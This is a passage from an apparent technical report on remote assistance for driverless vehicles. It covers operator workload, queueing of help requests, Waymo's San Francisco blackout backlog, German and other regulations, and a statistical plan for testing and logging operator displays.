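Each request should label its certainty and urgency separately. Ranking requests by certainty alone would put a car that is certainly stuck in an empty car park ahead of one that is 20% likely to be blocking an ambulance, even though the possible ambulance blockage should come first.

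### When there is too little to do

Reducing needless messages gives operators more time for each request, but it can also leave them with long uneventful periods. It is hard to stay attentive during these periods, especially if the system is nearly always right. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people overlooked more of a system's failures when it was more reliable. Even with an unreliable system, they found fewer failures than people who did the task by hand. The paper also notes that both experts and novices become complacent, so experience alone is unlikely to prevent it.

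Some participants in a Swedish truck study became bored within an hour and a half. Remote assistants at Aurora work 12-hour day or night shifts, according to Interiano. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and Tesla uses software to detect inattention. Regular breaks seem more dependable than the software, because a person can look at a screen without thinking about what is on it.

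Too little work can also make people intervene too often. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, found that participants who watched only three vehicles tended to micromanage them, sending for help when the vehicles didn't need it. This was a short experiment, and over a long shift an operator with little to do may become inattentive instead.

### How many vehicles one remote monitor can watch

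Earlier studies estimate that one person can cover between two and 12 vehicles. Some companies hope for far more, and *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* mentions commercial models in which one remote operator supervises over 30. Bogg and Birrell attribute much of the disagreement to studies that mixed watching vehicles with helping them, since the time spent helping depends on the problem.

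Their own participants only watched. About once every ten minutes, each vehicle made a stop designed to prompt an intervention, so larger fleets also required more frequent decisions.

| Fleet size | Average time between these stops | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 min 20 s | Too many needless interventions |
| 5 | 2 min | Best situation awareness; good monitoring |
| 7 | 1 min 26 s | Good monitoring |
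| 9 | 1 min 7 s | Sources disagree |

According to the paper's abstract, participants could temporarily manage nine vehicles without a significant loss of performance. Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025) reports that performance "dropped considerably" with nine. Both statements could be true if performance fell but varied too much among the 24 participants for the fall to be statistically significant. Because each trial lasted only 15 minutes, a company should treat nine as a short-term maximum at best.

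The university's recommended limit of five vehicles also depends on how often they stop. If real vehicles stopped this way once an hour instead of six times, an operator monitoring five of them would make a decision only every 12 minutes. She could probably watch more vehicles, but boredom would become a greater problem. Decisions per hour are therefore a better guide to her workload than the number of vehicles.

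Participants took 13 s on average to respond. In a real centre, the stuck vehicle would then also have to wait for a remote assistant.

In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles* (2023), Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues studied a job that combined these roles. Fifteen employees of the truck manufacturer Scania each supervised ten simulated trucks driving between two depots. They kept the trucks evenly spaced and dealt with five events. In one, a bathtub blocked part of the road, and a truck requested permission to cross the side line. In others, the participant had to move to a second workstation and drive the truck through a puddle or to a loading bay.

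Several participants thought they could easily watch ten trucks if problems came one at a time, but they worried about several trucks needing help at once or one problem causing another. The study didn't measure how performance changed with the number of trucks, so this is the participants' opinion, not a tested limit.

Several participants missed alerts, although each alert came with a sound and appeared as a notice in three places on the screen. The most prominent of the three notices disappeared after a few seconds to avoid distracting them. An alert should probably stay visible until the operator acknowledges it, particularly if she may be driving another truck when it arrives.

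Participants also wanted the system to rank alerts so they would know when to drop one task for another. Andersson and colleagues point out that the ranking has to reflect the whole operation. A truck with a minor fault at a depot entrance may hold up more vehicles than one with a serious fault in a lay-by.

### How long a request waits

Colley and colleagues argue that the number of vehicles one remote assistant can cover depends on how long a vehicle can go without attention and whether another operator can take its request. Queueing theory provides a way to calculate how long a vehicle will wait for an operator.

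Suppose 60 vehicles each send one request an hour, each request takes a minute on average, and two operators answer. The operators receive 60 requests an hour and can handle 120, so they are busy half the time. But requests don't arrive at even intervals or all take the same time. Three may arrive within a few seconds, and one may take four minutes.

Let *A* be the average number of requests that arrive in the average time it takes to handle one, which here is 1. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely (following an exponential distribution), Erlang's formula gives the share of requests that wait for one of two operators as *A*²/(2 + *A*), or a third. The mean wait, counting requests that don't wait at all, is that share multiplied by the average handling time and divided by (2 − *A*), or 20 s. Requests that do wait take a minute on average to reach an operator, and about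 one in 22 of all requests waits more than two minutes.

| Requests per hour | Time operators are busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 33% | 20 s |
| 70 | 58% | 43% | 31 s |
| 100 | 83% | 76% | 2 min 16 s |
| 110 | 92% | 88% | 5 min 16 s |
| 120 or more | 100% | Nearly all | Grows without limit |

Ten extra requests an hour add 11 seconds to the mean wait when operators are busy half the time, but three minutes when they are already handling 100 requests an hour. A needless message causes more delay when operators are busier. A company could raise the sending threshold for low-risk requests at busy times, as long as it leaves the threshold for vehicles in dangerous places unchanged.

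If requests triple to 180 an hour, the operators at first fall behind by about one request a minute. In a real fleet the queue eventually stops growing, unlike in the formula, because a car that is stopped and waiting for an answer usually sends no further requests. Each moving car sends three requests an hour, so 40 moving cars keep both operators fully busy. The other 20 cars, a third of the fleet, are stopped at any moment and blocking the road or a parking space. Two of them are receiving help, and the other 18 wait about nine minutes each.

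A better detector can shorten the queue without hiring more operators. If the 60 requests an hour come from the original detector, about 50 are unnecessary. Raising its specificity to 99% would cut the total to about 20 an hour and the mean wait to under 2 s. Even one operator could then keep the mean wait to 30 s.

Combining small teams also helps. Ten separate pairs of operators, each pair covering 60 vehicles, would need 20 people and have a mean wait of 20 s. One shared team of 12 could cover all 600 vehicles with a mean wait of about 13 s, because an operator is less likely to sit idle while a request waits elsewhere. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) found a similar benefit when one team of remote operators, instead of three separate teams, supervised vehicles merging into traffic across three counties.

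But a company that uses pooling to reduce its staff also loses spare capacity. The 12 operators are busy 83% of the time, so a 20% rise in requests would overwhelm them, while the original 20 could almost handle a doubling if they shared their work. Certification also reduces the benefit of pooling, because a request at Waymo may have to wait for a certified assistant while others are free.

Companies can also limit the number of requests. Zoox monitors its staff's workload in real time, according to its letter to Markey. If necessary, it brings in more staff, transfers sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars off the road is a good safeguard, but it works slowly if they are already carrying passengers.

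### The San Francisco blackout

Erlang's formula assumes that vehicles request help independently of one another. That assumption failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. At its peak, 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

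Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may occasionally request confirmation before it proceeds. On one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requests arrived close together that they created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that delayed responses added to congestion in some cases. It paused the service in the area, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

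Waymo doesn't say how many requests there were or how long they waited. A rough calculation suggests that the total may not have been the main problem. If one in ten of the 7,000 crossings had led to a one-minute request, there would have been 700 minutes of work. Seventy assistants, the number Waymo reported two months later, could have done that in ten minutes if they had nothing else to do. More likely, many requests arrived together, each took much longer than a minute, or only some of the assistants were free and certified to answer them. The 7,000 also excludes cars that never got across the junction.

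Stanford CIS observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival works badly in this situation. If the fifth car in a line sent the first request, an assistant could approve its plan without getting it any closer to the junction. The system should group requests from cars that block each other and put the front car's request first.

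Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. In effect, this raises the threshold for a request when the cause is already known, which makes sense because asking hundreds of times whether the power is out adds little information. But an outage notice doesn't show whether a police officer is directing traffic at a particular junction, so the car still needs to send a request when the scene is unclear.

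Unlike a power cut, which affects one city, some emergencies could affect many. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a case where 147,000 vehicles need a remote driver at once and the United States has only 19,072, or nearly eight vehicles per driver. Operators could clear the requests in about eight minutes if each vehicle needed only a minute of advice, but the last vehicle would wait more than two hours if each needed someone to drive it for 20 minutes. Vehicles that can carry out a simple instruction by themselves are therefore much easier to support in a large emergency.

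### Seventy assistants for 3,000 vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at a time. That works out to about 43 vehicles per assistant, but the assistants only answer requests and don't watch the vehicles continuously, and not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once. Coventry University recommends five vehicles per person for continuous watching. At that ratio, Waymo would need 600 people on duty to watch the whole fleet.

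We also can't tell from the ratio how often the vehicles request help. Waymo's fleet drives about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If all 70 assistants spent half their time on one-minute requests, they would answer one for every 11 miles the fleet drives. If each request took ten seconds instead, they would answer one for every two miles. If they spent only a tenth of their time on one-minute requests, they would answer one for every 57 miles. All three rates are compatible with Waymo's figures, and some of the 70 also handle collisions and talk to the police. These rates exclude requests that the vehicles resolve before anyone answers.

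Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* that Markey asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate after none of the seven companies disclosed how often their remote assistants step in. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Waymo called its figures trade secrets but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan staffing, so it has the data an outsider would need to check the queue.

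May Mobility argued that the numbers would be misleading because companies don't measure them in the same way. This is a fair objection to publishing a request rate by itself. A company could halve its rate by raising the threshold for sending a request, and look better even if more of its vehicles got stuck without sending one. But the objection is weaker if companies also have to publish how many stuck vehicles sent no request, how many requests were needless, and how long the slowest 1% of requests took to be answered.

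## What the rules require and how to test the display

Most rules for automated vehicles concern how the vehicle drives. German law also covers what the vehicle has to send to its remote supervisor. The Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. The details are in an implementing ordinance, Gesetze im Internet's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which took effect on 1 July 2022. Both are in force, and lawmakers last amended them in May 2026.

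The legal term for the operator is Technical Supervisor. She does the work of a remote assistant. She can release a manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving, but the vehicle must be able to drive without her constant attention.

### What a German vehicle has to show

The Act gives the most detail on cases like the delivery van that blocks a lane beside a solid line. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, section 1e requires it to enter a minimal risk condition. It must then propose manoeuvres and supply the data the supervisor needs to decide whether to release one. Under section 1f, she must release a manoeuvre if the car has displayed it, the data allow her to judge the situation, and it wouldn't endanger traffic.

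The requirement about data matters most for the display. If the video has frozen, or the van hides the oncoming lane, the operator can't judge the situation and has no duty to release the car. A screen with only "approve" and "reject" gives her no way to report this, which is another reason to include a "can't tell" button.

When the system has some other problem, the vehicle doesn't have to propose anything. It can prompt the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre and carry it out by itself. A German company could therefore use a status display for a confusing puddle, but it needs a suggested correction for the solid line. That requirement is a problem if the suggestions are unreliable, because in the icing experiment wrong advice did more harm when it came as a command. But the Act doesn't fix the order of the display, so the screen could show the scene and the doubtful point first and the suggestion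 a few seconds later.

The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. This check does not cover legality, so it may not catch mistakes about traffic rules.

Section 14 of the ordinance requires the supervisor to investigate what triggered a minimal risk condition and whether it was necessary, and to document the result, before she may end it. In practice, this means the display has to show the reason for the stop, although Wolf and Diermeyer's experts would have left explanations off the permanent display. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, the company has to remove it at once, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the stored data.

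The Act requires the vehicle to alert the supervisor with "sufficient" time in reserve but specifies no times in seconds. Schrank and colleagues interpret the law to mean that her help can never be time-critical, since she steps in only after the vehicle has stopped. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, also has to provide computer systems "suitable" for her duties. Section 13 of the ordinance gives no way to measure suitability, so a company could meet these requirements with a mediocre display.

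The requirements for the supervisor are much more specific. She needs an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, training from the manufacturer, and a licence for that class of vehicle. She may delegate to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. They must train with the manufacturer at least once a year and pass a practical exam that includes simulated malfunctions. A company could easily add wrong suggestions to that exam, though section 14 doesn't mention them.

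There is little practical experience with these rules so far. The digital industry association Bitkom wrote in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that Germany's move from trials to regular operation had stalled.

### Rules elsewhere

| Where | Rule | Status in October 2026 | What it means for messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, driver in the vehicle | Road Traffic Act, sections 1a and 1b | In force since 2017 | The driver must be able to see, hear or feel a takeover request, with sufficient time to respond |
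| Germany, remote assistance | Road Traffic Act, sections 1d to 1l, and the 2022 ordinance | In force | The vehicle proposes a manoeuvre and supplies the data to judge it |
| Germany, remote driving | 2025 ordinance | In force since December 2025 | The remote driver counts as the driver |
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 | In force since 2022 | A remote person may confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes, but may not drive |
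| United Nations | Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | In force since 2021 | After a takeover request, the car waits at least 10 s before it starts to stop by itself, except after a severe failure |
| United Kingdom | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed in May 2024; government plans the full scheme for the second half of 2027 | A person in charge gets a set period to respond to a takeover request |
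| California | SB 1246 | Signed on 30 September 2026; definitions apply from July 2028 | Defines what remote assistants and remote drivers may do |
| United States, federal | No standard for remote assistance | None in force | None |

A vehicle with EU approval doesn't need a separate German operating permit, but it still has to meet the technical requirements in section 1e, including those on proposals and data. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due for a vote in June 2026. Even if it passed then, it couldn't take effect before early 2027.

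The German remote-driving rules, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), express latency as the distance in metres that the vehicle travels without the remote driver's control, which is easier to picture than a time. At 50 km/h, a delay of 250 ms is 3.5 m, most of a car's length. Training must cover latency, video faults, and the effects of workload on situation awareness. The keeper must also commission independent research on how the work affects the remote driver and submit a final report after 36 months. No similar duty applies to remote assistance, although the transport ministry must evaluate the law as a whole.

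Companies can also follow voluntary guides. The British Standards Institution publishes BSI Flex 1886, on the technical system for remote operation, and BSI Flex 1887, on human factors. In the United States, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for remote assistance in November 2023. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticised it for not identifying the risks that remote assistance could introduce. After a crash, a court could ask why a company ignored these guides.

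### Whether advice counts as driving

In his February letters, Senator Edward J. Markey argued that specific instructions to an automated driving system can be hard to distinguish from direct control. He wants all remote operations for American vehicles to be in the United States. A later report by his staff adds that remote assistants should generally hold a US driver's licence and that companies need evidence-based limits on latency. It also calls for safety benchmarks before companies expand, with stricter safeguards for vehicles without a safety driver. The report proposes no numerical limits.

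The licence requirement would affect Waymo most, because half of its remote assistants work overseas and need only a local licence. Germany already requires a licence for this work, but SB 1246 doesn't.

The companies argue that their systems can perform every driving task safely without remote help, and that an assistant only gives advice. On this view, an assistant is more like a passenger giving directions than a driver, so rules written for drivers don't fit her work. For instance, reaction time at the wheel has little to do with judging whether a van is parked.

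This is a good argument against giving assistants a driver's legal duties, but a weak one against regulating them at all. In Austin, the assistant's answer concerned a fact that the car couldn't establish, and the car acted on it. Germany more sensibly treats a remote driver as the driver and gives the supervisor separate duties that match what she can see and decide. Where a reply can set a vehicle in motion, a company can test its display as safety equipment without waiting for a similar law.

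### Choosing the operators and their workload

The test has to show whether the display's intended users make the right decision in time, including when the vehicle is wrong. Schrank and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for part of this because its participants had the right technical background. They spent 5 to 10 minutes exploring the workplace before the experimenter guided them through each kind of request. But all were between 23 and 31, only four were women, and 82% had never used a highly automated vehicle.

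A company should test its own operators, for example 60 of them, drawn from every shift and site and including newly qualified staff. Operators who work overseas should take the test there, over their usual connection. Safety drivers need a separate test in a vehicle on a closed track, because they have to watch the road and handle the controls as well as respond to the message.

To add workload, Schrank and colleagues played a digit every five seconds and had participants report whether it matched the previous digit or, in the harder version, the one before that. This makes the load equal for everyone, but real interruptions are more complicated. German law requires a supervisor to contact the passengers immediately once the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, so she may be calming someone down while she studies the video. The test should therefore include passenger calls and second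 requests that arrive before she has finished the first. It should also include long quiet periods and some sessions at the end of a shift.

### Preparing the trials

Each operator could handle 60 requests, divided as follows. The numbers are a suggestion, and a company whose messages are mostly needless should include more needless ones.

| Type of trial | Number | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
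| Needed request, right suggestion | 36 | The van is parked, and the car proposes to pass when clear | Approve |
| Needless request | 12 | The car is waiting at an ordinary red light | "No help needed" |
| Wrong suggestion | 5 | The path runs through the spot where the van's driver is stepping out | Reject |
| Outdated suggestion | 3 | The path was clear when the car sent the request, but a fire engine has since blocked it | Reject |
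| Degraded video | 4 | The image is frozen, or too blurred to show the van's lights | "Can't tell" |

Schrank and colleagues' three scenarios contained no deliberately wrong suggestions, so good results there can't show that operators would catch one. To test this, a company can take wrong suggestions from its own records or create them by altering the vehicle's data. The German ordinance explicitly allows artificial faults in approval tests.

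Two experienced reviewers should confirm beforehand that each fault is visible on the display, because operators could catch an invisible fault only by luck. The faults should also vary, and could include missed objects, misread traffic rules and bad predictions. At least a few should lie outside the area that the display marks, to test whether operators look beyond it.

As in normal training, the company should tell participants that the system can make mistakes, but not how often or in which trials. If they know that five suggestions are wrong, they will look for five. The order should be random, except that each operator should see at least 20 sound suggestions before the first bad one, so that she has time to develop a habit of approving. The person who runs the session shouldn't know the order either, since a pause or a glance could give it away.

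A second group of 60 operators should handle the same scenes with a status display that makes no suggestions. Their error rate is *N* in the earlier formula for the minimum reliability of advice. *R* and *W*, the error rates with right and wrong advice, come from the first group's results. With only the first group, a company can measure how often people follow bad suggestions but can't tell whether they would do better with no suggestions.

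The company should turn off the vehicle's safety check while scoring the operators' decisions. Otherwise, the check may hide the display's flaws by stopping bad plans that operators approve. Engineers can run the same decisions through the check afterwards to see how many bad approvals it catches.

### What to measure

The company should report **correct decisions** separately for each type of trial, because an average would hide an operator's habit of approving or rejecting everything. For example, an operator who approves every plan gets all 36 sound suggestions right but misses every wrong one. After some trials, the researcher should also ask operators for their reasons, because an operator who rejects a path as too narrow may not have noticed the man stepping into it.

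The clock should run from when the message appears until the operator sends her answer. Requests she never answers should count among the slowest replies. A small test provides little information about the slowest 5% of replies. It takes 59 independent trials to be 95% confident that the slowest reply observed is at least as slow as the true 95th percentile.

**Situation awareness.** The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire in which the operator rates the demands on her attention (demand), how much attention she had available (supply), and how well she understood the scene (understanding). The score is understanding − (demand − supply). If she rates demand 5, supply 6 and understanding 6, the score is 6 − (5 − 6) = 7. SART is quick, but an operator who unknowingly missed a cyclist may still rate her understanding highly.

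The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) avoids this problem. The researcher blanks the screens without warning and asks the operator questions with known answers, such as where the cyclist was, whether she was moving, and whether she would reach the van before the car did. The interruption makes the measured reply time unreliable, so these questions need separate trials.

**Workload.** The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Schrank and colleagues used it after every trial, but with 60 trials it would be better to use it after each block of 15. They also counted correct answers in the digit task, which helps check the ratings because an operator who replies as fast as before but makes more mistakes with the digits has less attention to spare.

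**Usability.** On the System Usability Scale, the operator rates their agreement with ten statements, which gives a score from 0 to 100. The scale can reveal a confusing menu, but a display that makes approval effortless could get an excellent score and still lead operators to approve bad plans.

### How many trials are enough

If operators catch every wrong suggestion in 300 independent trials, they may still miss about 1% of them in the long run. For a true miss rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

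*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 300, this gives 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

Only trials with a wrong suggestion count towards the 300, so the plan gives each of the 60 operators five such trials, out of 3,600 trials in all. If a company reported "no errors in 300 requests" but only 25 of those requests contained a wrong suggestion, it would have shown only that the miss rate is probably below 11%.

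Operators will probably miss some of the 300. If they miss 15, the observed miss rate is 5% and the upper limit is just under 8%.

The 300 trials aren't fully independent either, because an operator who misses one wrong suggestion is more likely to miss another. A common adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per operator and *ρ* is the correlation between trials by the same operator. With five trials each and a correlation of 0.3, the 300 trials are equivalent to only about 136 independent ones, and the upper limit with no misses rises to 2.2%. If everyone sees the same five wrong suggestions, the test also shows only how people handle those five. It would be better to prepare 50 and show each to six operators.

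Comparing two displays also takes many trials. If a new design halves the share of wrong suggestions that operators miss, from 20% to 10%, the company would need about 200 independent trials with each display to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With nine people per display, as in the icing experiment, researchers can detect only large effects unless each person completes many trials.

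Even a perfect result in the full test does not rule out serious errors in a large fleet. Suppose vehicles send 10,000 requests a day and 2% of their suggestions are wrong. If operators miss 1% of these errors, they would approve two bad plans a day. Whether anyone is hurt would then depend on the vehicle's check and on whether anyone is in its path.

Testing for rarer events takes an impractical number of trials. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a million ends in a serious crash, a company would need about three million trials with no serious crash. At 45 seconds each, that is 37,500 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. More trials also wouldn't make the test fully realistic. A simulator contains only the scenes someone thought to build, and participants know nobody can get hurt. Wrong suggestions may also be rarer on real roads than in the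 test, which could make operators more complacent.

A small simulator study can show that a display is bad. If 12 of 20 operators approve a path through a pedestrian, the company doesn't need a larger sample to reject the design. But if all 20 catch the mistake, the true miss rate could still be 14%.

### What to log in service

The fleet in this example would generate three million requests in 300 days, so investigators can use records from real operation to study questions they couldn't answer with a simulator. The records are useful only if investigators can reconstruct from them what the operator knew.

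Section 1g of the German Act lists 13 kinds of data that the keeper has to store, including the vehicle's position and speed, the times when a supervisor released manoeuvres, the network's latency and bandwidth, and the commands and information that others sent to the vehicle. The keeper has to store them whenever the supervisor intervenes and whenever there is an accident, near-accident, unplanned swerve or disruption. The list doesn't mention the message or image on the supervisor's screen, so from these data alone an investigator could establish when she released the car, but not whether she could see the van's door opening.

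A fuller log would contain the following:

| Item | What to store | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Exact text, buttons and marks, with the software version | Whether the wording was clear |
| Image | The frames that appeared on the operator's screen, with the time the camera took each one | Whether she could have seen the problem |
| Suggestions | Every plan the vehicle offered, and any that the software removed first | Whether she had a good option |
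| Reply | The button, path or label she chose, or the lack of an answer | What she decided |
| Times | When the vehicle detected the problem and sent the request, when she saw, opened and answered it, and when her reply arrived | Where any delay arose |
| Vehicle action | Whether it followed, delayed or refused the reply, and why | Whether its own check worked |
| Outcome | The next minute of driving, and any later correction | Whether the decision was right |

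The image has to come from the operator's screen, because the vehicle's original recording may be sharper than what she saw or contain frames that never reached her. The vehicle's and the centre's clocks also have to be synchronised. If the vehicle's clock is half a second ahead, a message that took 0.15 s will seem to have arrived before the vehicle sent it.

These recordings will include passers-by and passengers, and Markey asked companies in his letter how long they keep such data and who can see it. In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority must delete the data it collects once it no longer needs it, and no later than three years after the vehicle stops operating. The authority may share non-personal data with universities for accident research, which gives outsiders some chance to check a company's claims.

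### Near misses and rejected advice

Crashes are too rare to guide most improvements to a display, but near misses are more common. A company should define them in advance and have software find them, because staff may hesitate to report their own mistakes. One possible rule would flag any case where, within 30 seconds of the vehicle acting on an operator's reply, it brakes harder than 4 m/s² or another road user has to brake or swerve. Motional's statement that remote assistance has contributed to no near misses is hard to interpret without a definition like this.

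Rejected advice is even more common. When an operator rejects the vehicle's plan or the vehicle refuses her reply, at least one of them may be wrong, and a reviewer can find out which. If the operator was right to reject the plan, the scene can become a new wrong-suggestion trial. If the vehicle was right to refuse her reply, the company should examine whether the message led to her mistake. It can then use the same recording to test new wording on other operators.

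The company should also review a random sample of approvals, because reviewing only disagreements would miss the most dangerous cases, in which the operator and the vehicle agree on a bad plan. If reviewers find no bad plans in 300 randomly chosen approvals, up to about 1% of all approvals could still be bad, by the same calculation as earlier.

A fall in rejections may mean either that the suggestions have improved or that operators have stopped checking them. A remote centre could help distinguish the two by planting requests during quiet periods. These would show recorded scenes with wrong suggestions, and no real vehicle would be waiting for the answer. Airport security systems similarly insert fictional weapons into X-ray images. One planted request a week for each of 100 operators would provide 5,200 trials a year under real working conditions. Operators should know that the centre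 does this, and real requests should always interrupt a planted one.

### Pass or fail

The company should set its numerical limits before the test, so that it can't adjust them to fit the results. A display passes only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The vehicle never treats silence, a lost connection or an expired reply as approval. A single violation is a fail.
- At the reliability measured on real requests, operators make fewer harmful errors with suggestions than with the status display.
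- The upper 95% limit for missed wrong suggestions, and not just the observed rate, is below the company's limit.
- The slowest 5% of replies arrive within the time budget, or the vehicle can wait safely for longer.
- Operators choose "can't tell" when the video doesn't show what they need, and the vehicle then stays put.
- The least experienced operators meet the same limits in the busiest trials.
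- An investigator who wasn't present can reconstruct any decision from the log.
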